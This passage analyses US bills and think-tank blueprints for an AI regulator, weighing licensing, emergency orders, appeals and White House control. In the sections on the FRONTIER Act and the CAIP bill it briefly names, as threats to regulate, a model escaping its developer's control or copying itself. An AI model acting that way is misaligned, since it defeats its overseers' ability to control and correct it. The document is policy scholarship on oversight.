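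The bill does not make clear whether the commission could use its own lawyers in court. Section 17 allows "the Commission or the Attorney General" to sue to enforce the commission's orders, so the commission could decide to sue without the Justice Department's agreement. But the section does not mention the commission's own lawyers. The FTC's statute does mention that agency's lawyers for several kinds of case, and the Justice Department could argue that without such wording its lawyers must conduct the case. Section 18 lets the commission ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal, again without specifying who would represent it. This omission matters because in 1994 the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by the Federal Election Commission that the Solicitor General, the Justice Department's advocate there, had not properly authorised.

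Bennet and Welch also gave private parties and states power to enforce the act. Section 16 would let anyone who claims that a platform has damaged them sue it in federal court or complain to the commission. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The commission would have to finish investigating a complaint about a platform's practices within 180 days and issue an order that the complainant could appeal, so it could not ignore a complaint about a favoured company. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would only have asked Congress to consider a role for the states.

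Court review under section 18 replaces the appeals within the executive branch that are available for a departmental agency's decisions. Anyone whose interests are harmed by a decision would have 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington or the one where they live. If commission staff made the decision, the person would first have to ask the commissioners to review it. The court could suspend the decision during the appeal and, under the ordinary standards for reviewing federal agencies, overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

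By contrast, a disputed export licence application can go up to the President, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review. Section 18 would also suit a licensing agency better because people other than the applicant can use it. A competitor might be able to challenge a licence that the agency had granted to a friend of the President. Any challenger would first have to show that the decision had injured them, which could be difficult for a member of the public worried about safety.

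Free-standing commissions often report to Congress directly, but S. 1671 does little to secure this. The chair would represent the commission on legislation, and any other commissioner could present a separate view, so a minority could at least warn Congress of White House pressure. The bill does not stop the Office of Management and Budget from requiring the commission to clear its testimony in advance. Congress has protected several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, from such requirements since 1974.

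Section 19 would require only one report, from a ten-member panel outside the commission. At least five years after the act became law, the President would set up the panel to study the commission's work and recommend whether it should continue. The President would choose two members, and the leaders of both parties in Congress would choose the other eight. The section sets no deadline for creating the panel, so a President could keep postponing the study.

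### What Executive Order 14215 would leave

Most of these gains depend on the White House having no regular part in the commission's work. Executive Order 14215 gave the White House such a part in February 2025 by ending independent agencies' exemption from its regulatory review.

OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) carries out the review. The agency must send it the draft of each significant rule with an analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. A rule is significant if, among other things, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raise novel policy issues. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for its review, but it can extend that period. It can also return the draft to the agency with its objections, and if the two cannot agree, the President can decide. The 2025 order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), adds several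 other duties.

| Section of the order | What it requires | What it would mean for a commission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Agencies send significant proposed and final rules to OIRA before publication | The White House could object to a rule before the public saw it |
| 4 | OMB sets performance standards for agency heads and reports on them to the President | Commissioners would have targets they did not choose |
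| 5 | OMB adjusts the release of funds to fit the President's priorities | OMB could block spending on a particular activity where the law allows |
| 6 | Chairs consult OMB and two White House policy councils, and each agency has a White House liaison | The chair would coordinate priorities with the President's staff |
| 7 | Employees follow the President's and Attorney General's interpretations of law | The commission's lawyers could not argue for a different reading without permission |

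The commission would lose the most independence in rulemaking. A rule that set the tests for frontier models would almost certainly raise novel policy issues, so OIRA would review both the proposed and final versions. The two reviews could add six months to an already slow process, and developers might release several new models in that time. The commissioners would still vote on each rule, but only after the White House had a chance to object to the text.

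There is a reasonable case for OIRA review. In The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), a former head of OIRA predicts that it will lead to better policy and points to earlier support from the American Bar Association and both parties in Congress. An AI regulator would make expensive decisions with little experience to guide it, and an outside check on its reasoning could catch mistakes. But Congress could provide that check without giving the White House a veto, by requiring the commission to publish its analysis and answer OIRA's comments while leaving the final decision to the commissioners. A bipartisan Senate bill of 2012 took roughly this approach to independent agencies.

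OIRA would not ordinarily review decisions on individual licences, but section 7 could still affect them. If the President declared that a certain kind of model fell outside the licensing law, the commission's staff would have to follow that reading when they handled applications, and its lawyers could not defend a different one in court without permission.

Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general are not federal employees, so the order does not limit what they can argue. Judges can reject the President's reading, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. The order would therefore leave the enforcement and court review provisions in sections 16 and 18 of S. 1671 largely unaffected.

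The information power in section 6(i) would survive too, because an executive order cannot override a statute. OMB might try to withhold money for a particular inquiry instead. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Order to Curb Independent Agencies Has an Open Legal Path* reports that the order's spending controls may be open to legal challenge.

The order remained in effect in July 2026, when The Regulatory Review discussed it in light of *Trump v. Slaughter*. A later President could repeal it, just as the current one extended the review. A new commission would be subject to the order even if its statute did not call it independent. Some of the order's duties apply only to "independent" agencies, a word that S. 1671 never uses for its commission, but section 3 of the order covers nearly every federal agency and section 7 covers every employee of the executive branch.

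A future bill could exempt the commission's rules from White House review, much as section 6(i) does for requests for information. The executive order requiring that review would then not apply to those rules, since it applies only as far as the law allows. The order also gives companies no right to sue, so a developer could not overturn a safety rule because the commission had published it without OIRA's approval. The White House would have to pressure the commissioners themselves, and the exemption would offer little protection if the President could dismiss them for refusing to submit a rule voluntarily.

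## Bills for an office inside an existing department

Both commission bills died in committee, and the main bills on frontier models since then have put the regulator inside an existing department, usually Commerce. Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham, who sponsored the commission bills, were mostly concerned with large platforms, whereas the later sponsors worried about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The federal government's specialists in those subjects already work in departments.

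An office inside a department answers to a Secretary, and through the Secretary to the President. This matters more when the office can stop a model's release, because companies and politicians then have good reason to pressure it. They have much less reason to pressure an office that can only inspect a model before release. The bills differ widely in the powers they would give the office, and few would create a licence for models.

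### Romney's framework and the AI Safety Review Office

In April 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published a framework on extreme AI risks with Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. The four senators said a regulator could sit in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a body that coordinates existing agencies, but they did not choose among these options. They wanted developers to need a licence before deploying a frontier model. The regulator could grade licences by risk, so that a safe model could be released as open source while a riskier one would be limited to vetted customers.

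Eight months later, the same four senators and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire settled on the Department of Commerce. On 19 December 2024, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department, led by a new Under Secretary.

The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it was general-purpose or designed for work in one of those fields, and if people in the United States could use it. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce could have recommended changes to this definition, but Congress would have had to enact them. The office would also have set rules for companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power,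 and those companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

The Under Secretary would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model and submit the results with a notice that it wanted to deploy. The evaluation would measure how much the model raised a risk above what a person could do without any frontier model. The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

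This is a veto, which is weaker than the framework's licence. The Under Secretary "may" review a model, and the bill forbids deployment only after the Under Secretary has prohibited it. A developer that had run the tests and given notice could deploy its model if the office did nothing. It could perhaps deploy even during a review, because the bill allows the Secretary to set timelines but imposes no waiting period. The bill also gives no express power to recall a model. A prohibition must follow a review, and a review starts with the developer's notice, so a model that had passed could apparently stay on the market after somebody discovered a new danger in it.

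The choice between a veto and a licence affects what political pressure can achieve. If a President left a licensing agency short of staff, applications would pile up and companies would complain, whereas if the AI Safety Review Office were short of staff, companies would release models without review. The Under Secretary would have had to report the number and outcomes of reviews to Congress each year, so Congress might have noticed a drop in reviews, but it would not have learned why the office had not acted on a particular model.

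S. 5616 went to the Senate Commerce Committee about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, and it lapsed. Romney left the Senate at the same time.

### Hawley and Blumenthal turn to the Energy Department

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) described it as a federal programme to evaluate the risks of AI systems. The Energy Department would run the programme. Developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to take part and provide information on request, and could not deploy their systems if they did not comply.

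This bill does not create a licensing system either, because companies must take part in the tests but a bad result would not bar a model from sale. The Secretary of Energy could perhaps delay a release by repeatedly requesting information, since a company must answer the requests in order to deploy its model. But under the bill, testing is mainly a way to learn about the risks, and the Secretary would have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year.

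Two years earlier the same senators had called for an "independent oversight body". The Energy Department is far from independent of the President, because its Secretary sits in the Cabinet. The change is easier to understand if the senators mainly meant independent of the companies, since government scientists would test the models. The department also runs national laboratories with very large computers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons, which a new commission would lack for years. The clearances matter because a test of whether a model can help build such a weapon probably has to be secret.

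In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Later that month Hawley argued in The Washington Post that models should have to undergo testing before deployment for national security reasons.

### Warner's two boards

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave an intelligence agency a large role in his first bill. The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. Government agencies and the Secretary of Commerce would choose its members.

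The board would identify the capabilities that make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This matters because Warner defined a frontier model by such capabilities and set no threshold of computing power. The board would also write best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and the risk of a developer's employees misusing its systems, but it would have no power over any particular release.

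At least 21 days before releasing a model, a developer would have to give it to the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. The developer would also have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could test the model against their own systems in a secure facility. The NSA would then send the developer security guidance, but the bill calls it "voluntary", so the developer could ignore it and release the model as planned.

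A developer that skipped this step would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. NIST's director would report the violation to the Attorney General, who would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over to the NSA. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public register before release, though a company could contest whether its model belonged there. No provision allows NIST to refuse an entry because the model is dangerous.

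Warner introduced S. 5061 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. Ten weeks later he tried to pass a stronger bill.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. The bill would establish an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board could set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers, and would get access to new models at least 45 days before release, more than twice as long as the NSA would have had under S. 5061. Developers would need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

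As described, the bill falls just short of licensing. The board would see every new model in advance and could penalise developers that broke its standards, but developers would not have to wait for its approval.

### Cruz's objection and the "independent judges"

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request for unanimous consent, as any one senator can. He said the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

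Warner replied in effect that the bill was already as small as it could be. He said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing, and that if Congress got safety wrong, it might never reach the questions about jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether anyone would trust companies heading toward the largest initial public offerings in history to regulate themselves. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to the safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

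Cruz's objection to the procedure was fair. The bill had no number, and passing it by consent would have created a regulator with power to write binding standards for a whole industry without any committee examining the wording. The complaint about excessive authority is harder to assess. It is somewhat persuasive about the power to set standards, which was broad, but less so about the board's power over releases, which, according to Roll Call, amounted to seeing a model 45 days before its release.

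Cruz's remark about judges could describe at least three arrangements. A federal judge might have to approve an order against a model before it took effect, much as with a search warrant. That judge would be better protected from the White House than any official in this section, because federal judges hold office for life and the President cannot dismiss them. Alternatively, a judge might only hear the company's challenge afterwards. The remark might also refer to administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies and are not federal judges in the constitutional sense.

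Prior approval by a judge would give companies the most protection, but it would slow the government's response in an emergency, and judges have no laboratory in which to check the government's tests. It would also do little to stop officials from leaving a dangerous model alone to please the White House, because judges would review only the actions that officials asked them to approve.

Cruz told the Senate he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had cited sources who considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let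 the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If those proposals came from the same talks, Cruz was willing to consider a greater power over model releases than any in Warner's bill, and his objection was to who would hold it.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the day of Warner's request, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to keep pushing for the AI Safety Board.

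### The FRONTIER Act

The House had begun with a much longer text, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026. It would have required the leading developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have licensed the auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the Secretary of Commerce had created the centre and that the draft would have established it in statute. Some in the industry objected to the audits and to how much data developers would have to share.

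Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sorts developers by size. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

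Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had done so. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

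Section 4(k) is a registration requirement, though it is worded like a licensing rule. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, but the statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Under Secretary cannot reject a complete statement because the company's models are unsafe. The fine for not having a statement is $10,000 a day, which would be trivial for a company of this size.

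The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. A very large developer would have to retain an "independent verification organisation" that holds a licence from the Under Secretary. This organisation would examine the developer's safety measures, including those for models used only internally, and report at least every six months. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the organisation would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate.

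A bad report would not stop a model's release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and the regulations could require some corrections, but a separate part of the bill gives someone else the power to halt a model.

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the verification organisation finds such a risk, it must notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. This order lasts at most 45 days, and the company can demand a hearing. A final order requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can then renew it only on a new finding. A company that disobeys an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

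Section 8 is a corrective power for emergencies. A company can sell a model without the Secretary's permission, and the government must show that the model is dangerous, whereas under a licensing regime the company would have to show that it was safe. The standard is also high enough that an official who merely doubted a developer's tests could not use section 8 to delay a release until better tests were available.

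Trahan's revision of 19 November 2026 would place an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The July bill would have created an Under Secretary but no office for that official to run. Establishing the office by law has some value in itself, because a Secretary could not abolish it or change its purpose by memorandum.

### Which proposals would license models

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires government approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill in the full sense. The table lists it with the others.

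| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Host | Control over release | Licence for models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on extreme risks | Romney, Reed, Moran, King; April 2024 | Left open | Licence before deployment | Yes | Led to S. 5616 |
| S. 5616 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan; December 2024 | Commerce | Developer tests and gives notice; Under Secretary may prohibit | No, a veto | Lapsed in January 2025 |
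| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal; September 2025 | Energy | Compulsory part in a testing programme | No | Not passed |
| S. 5061 | Warner; July 2026 | NIST, with access for the NSA | Access 21 days before release | No | In committee |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz; September 2026 | Commerce | Access 45 days before release; binding standards | No | Blocked by Cruz |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte; July 2026 | Commerce | Audits; emergency orders | No, for inspectors only | Trahan's revision in November 2026 |
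| MONITOR Act | Schiff; 2026 | Commerce | Government approval before release | Yes | Before Congress in December 2026 |

Two other proposals were less developed: a framework that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, put forward in October 2026, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act. In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced a different bill with the same short name, which deals with AI-generated images of sexual abuse. A framework or an outline can name a department, but only statutory wording can settle whether a Secretary may reverse an expert's decision.

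### Who could overrule the office

Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary makes the first decision and must explain any prohibition to the company. The company can ask the Under Secretary to reconsider or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to "confirm or change the determination as the Secretary considers appropriate". The bill sets no standard for the Secretary's decision and does not require the Secretary to give reasons. A company that lost the technical argument could therefore appeal on other grounds, such as jobs or competition with China, to a politician who is free to accept them.

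A company can appeal to the Secretary against a prohibition, but nobody can appeal if the Under Secretary clears a dangerous model or never reviews it. Export licensing is better balanced because other departments can appeal against a licence they think should not be issued, whereas under S. 5616 the Under Secretary only has to coordinate with other agencies.

The FRONTIER Act reverses the order of decision. The Secretary issues the emergency order and must consult the Under Secretary, but under section 8(b) does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Under Secretary, who is the bill's technical expert, therefore could not act alone even in an emergency. This is defensible because shutting down a model that millions of people use is a very large decision, and many people would want it to rest with a senior official who answers to an elected President.

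A company can challenge a provisional emergency order by requesting a hearing within ten days of the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government bears the burden of proof, but the Secretary may pick the hearing officer. Until the order is final, courts can hear only constitutional claims. After that, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it.

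Obernolte's bill also makes an improper order hard to hide. The Secretary must send every order, with any technical assessment, to four congressional committees within three days, and must publish final orders with sensitive details removed. Congress could then check whether a Secretary had shut down a critic's model on weak evidence.

These safeguards are much weaker when the Secretary does nothing. If the Secretary never issues an order, Congress receives no notice and a judge has nothing to review. State attorneys general offer a partial remedy. They could sign up to receive the inspectors' reports and referrals, and could sue a developer that breaks the reporting and inspection rules, but they could not shut down a model. If the federal Attorney General files a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continues. A President who wanted to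 spare a company could have the Justice Department take over the case and then settle it on easy terms. The bill would also forbid states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk reporting and audit rules on developers.

Nearly all of these bills give the Attorney General a role. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary could fine a company, but only the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law. Under S. 5061, the Attorney General would do all the enforcement, so if a developer gave the NSA nothing, the agency could not itself compel the developer to comply. The Justice Department could therefore decline to act on an office's decision even if the decision was right and the Secretary supported it.

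White House regulatory review would also cover the rules these offices wrote. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue its main regulations, and a single review could take half that time. The Under Secretary may later raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, but may not lower them. The White House or industry could therefore press the Under Secretary to narrow the law's coverage, but only Congress could extend it.

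Section 8(l) is the only serious attempt in these texts to bind the President. It makes the emergency procedure the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could challenge it in court. The President could still tell the Secretary to issue an order, or dismiss a Secretary who refused. But the order would need a written finding and would have to hold up in court, which is a real constraint on a President who wanted to punish a company. The clause applies only to restrictions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could still restrict the same model for another reason, such as keeping it away from China.

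### The export-licence demand of June 2026

The Commerce Department has already used its existing power over exports to control a frontier model without any of these bills. In June 2026, when Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, the department demanded export licences for Anthropic's models. It later rescinded the demand.

The administration treated the matter as one of national security, the usual ground for an export control. There is a practical case for what it did, since no agency had the power to hold back a dangerous model, and a government that believed it faced one would naturally use whatever law it had. Export licensing also moves faster than legislation, and the department could drop the requirement as quickly as it had imposed it.

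An export licence is a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe. It governs who may receive a technology abroad, so in principle it leaves an American customer free to use a model that could help to make a weapon. The company applying for the licence also has few ways to defend itself, because a disputed application can go up to the President for a final decision and the courts have little power to review it. If officials singled out a company for political reasons, that would be hard to prove, and honest officials would find it equally hard to show that they had not.

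Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." On 4 August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain itself. According to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they complained that the administration had treated models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazardly and that its standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque.

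Critics objected more to how the department had acted than to its having the power, so a bill that left the power there could address much of the criticism. S. 5616 would have required a standard evaluation, a deadline and an explanation to the company. The FRONTIER Act would add notice to Congress and court review. But neither bill would have changed who made the decision. The Secretary of Commerce who presided over the June demand would also have heard the appeal under S. 5616, and would have signed the order under the FRONTIER Act.

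### Voluntary review and the White House

The administration's policy was milder than its action against Anthropic. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In July the White House was in advanced talks with developers about safety and security standards for new models, according to press reports collected in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The roundup also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an "independent regulator" to vet models with input from industry.

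By early October the framework for the review was still secret, and Democrats were pressing the White House about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and a group of technology executives had signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It added that codifying the steps in law might make sense "over time". When asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied that they were "outstanding people".

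Even a voluntary review may need protection from politics, because a company that sells to the government, or fears another export-licence demand, may not feel free to refuse it. The officials who carry out the review then have real influence, without the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that a statute would provide for.

Those officials have also been moving closer to the President. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration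 was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

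None of this required a change in the law, because no law had fixed the centre's place or its chain of command. A statute like the ones in this section would make it harder to repeat. If Congress gave a decision to a named Under Secretary, a White House adviser could not lawfully make it, and an order signed by the wrong official could be challenged. The adviser could still press the Under Secretary before the decision, and the Under Secretary might give in because the President could dismiss them.

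## Blueprints from academics, think tanks and companies

Scholars, advocacy groups and companies do not need committee votes, so they could give a licensing agency as much protection as they liked. Most have written at length about what the agency should be able to do but very little about who could give it orders. One group worked out a permit system in enough detail to show where someone could apply pressure, and research on drug regulation helps explain how an agency can resist pressure without formal protection.

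In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a specialist federal agency that would classify algorithms by risk, set standards, and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers showed they were safe. Tutt modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because complex algorithms, like drugs, can do serious harm in ways that are hard to predict or trace to a cause.

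### Two plans for a Frontier AI Systems Administration

In early 2024, two organisations proposed licensing agencies with almost the same name. One was Gladstone AI, a company the State Department had commissioned to write an action plan on catastrophic AI risks. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the resulting plan, recommended that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and issue licences. The plan does not represent the department's views.

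The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research organisation in Washington, then published a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), that would create a similar agency. CAIP presents the bill as the counterpart of the regulatory part of Gladstone's plan, though it did not endorse everything Gladstone suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in his commentary *RTFB*.

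| | CAIP's model bill | Gladstone's action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A new agency instead of an existing one | A new agency; its summary does not place it inside or outside a department |
| Leader | One Administrator, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Unspecified in its summary |
| Removal | No fixed term or limit on dismissal in Mowshowitz's account | Unspecified in its summary |
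| Money | Application fees, with no amounts | Unspecified in its summary |
| What needs permission | Separate permits for hardware, training, holding a model's weights, and deployment | Development and deployment above certain thresholds |
| Emergency powers | The President may act for up to a year, after which Congress must agree | Suspension of licences, up to a general moratorium |
| Main reason | Companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk | Competition pushes developers to neglect safety and security |

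Neither organisation gave resisting the White House as a reason for its agency. Harris and colleagues worried that another country might steal a model or that a developer might lose control of one, and they thought temporary rules were too weak for such risks. They also wrote that existing offices could take over some of the functions they had proposed for new bodies, so they may have been willing to compromise even on having a separate agency.

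Gladstone's agency would also come only after one to three years of interim safeguards, which the executive branch would impose and a task force from several departments would oversee. Congress would create the agency for the longer term. The President's officials would therefore write the first rules, and the new agency would probably start from them.

The Administrator is the weak point in CAIP's bill. If the text sets no limit on removal, the President can dismiss the Administrator for any reason, and no fellow commissioners can outvote an Administrator who does what the President wants. Jules Robins, one of Mowshowitz's readers, thought the bill relied heavily on top officials who embraced its spirit. That reliance makes the President's choice of Administrator very important.

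### How CAIP's agency would decide an application

The bill gives individual applications more protection than it gives the Administrator. A company with a "high-concern" model would apply to a panel of three human officials called "AI judges". The agency would pick the judges at random for each case, and they would have 60 days to decide, with help from private technical experts. A company that lost could appeal to a standing board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts.

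Random selection makes it harder to steer a favoured company's application to a friendly official. But the Administrator appoints all the judges, so a President who controlled the Administrator could gradually fill the pool with sympathetic people. That would be slower and more noticeable than pressuring an Under Secretary directly.

Mowshowitz objected that the appeals are "structurally backwards", because a company gets several chances to reverse a refusal even though approving a dangerous model would be the worse mistake. Robins pointed out that a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge an Administrator who was not cautious enough, which partly answers this objection. That official seems to be the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, and Robins feared that confidentiality rules could obstruct this deputy.

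An internal challenger of this kind would have filled a gap in Romney's bill, S. 5616, which allowed only the company to appeal. But the deputy would need some protection from dismissal, since few officials will sue their own agency if the President can fire them at will.

The panels would have broad discretion. They would score each application against rubrics. For permission to train a model, these would include how well the developer could predict the model's capabilities and what the developer would do if the prediction proved wrong. For permission to deploy one, they would include evidence that the model behaves as intended and the danger that it could copy itself or help someone build a weapon. The agency would set the passing score. One factor would be the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

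Mowshowitz worried that insiders would get easy permits while companies the administration disliked would wait or be refused. Officials have a reason to consider reputation, because a developer determined to evade the rules could satisfy almost any fixed checklist. If a panel could consider only the checklist, it would need a much stricter one for everybody. But with a vague standard and a removable Administrator, even a judge would find it very hard to distinguish a refusal based on reputation from a political one.

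It might also be unlawful. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", meaning that the government would suppress speech before anyone could hear it. Mowshowitz thought people at Cato made this complaint too readily. Courts have not settled how far a model or its output counts as speech. If either does, the Supreme Court's old cases on film licensing suggest that a permit system would need definite standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. CAIP's deadline and appeals would help the bill meet that test, but the reputation score would be the hardest part to defend.

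### Thresholds, emergencies and money

Both plans would let the agency change which models need a licence. Harris and colleagues suggested that regulators work backwards from a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a state-of-the-art system from scratch. In their example, regulators would aim to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4.

Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) examined the plan's tiers, which began at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Gladstone would have considered models in the top tier too dangerous to develop, and by one estimate GPT-4 was already in that tier. Someone from Gladstone replied that the numbers were only illustrations and that any fixed number would soon be out of date because the field was changing so fast. They added that the plan gave the regulator broad freedom to set rules for the same reason.

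CAIP's bill starts lighter duties at 10^24 operations and has the Administrator review the thresholds for high-concern models every year. This annual review suits a fast-moving technology better than S. 5616, under which Congress would have to enact every change. It would also let a President who can direct the Administrator remove a whole class of models from the licensing system without intervening in any individual application.

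CAIP's bill would let the President suspend permits, seize a model's weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether in an emergency. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, added that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval, which implies that the agency could use them before getting that approval. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but could not see an alternative, since somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system at short notice, and voters can at least remove a President. Gladstone would have let a company sue for its losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified. A President could still order a critic's model off the market, but the right to sue would make such an order expensive for the government.

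CAIP's proposal focused more on limiting industry influence than on limiting White House influence. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than the normal federal process allows and pay up to 150 percent of base pay for many posts. It would charge application fees, with exemptions for research and open-source projects. These rules might keep the staff honest and competent, but they would not protect the agency from a President who wanted a different decision.

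### CAIP's second bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had supported an independent regulator from early on. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged Congress to enact the senators' plan for licences from an "independent oversight body". CAIP suggested thresholds and a fast track for harmless systems, but did not say who would lead or fund the body. The only budget increase it requested was for the Bureau of Industry and Security, to enforce export controls on chips.

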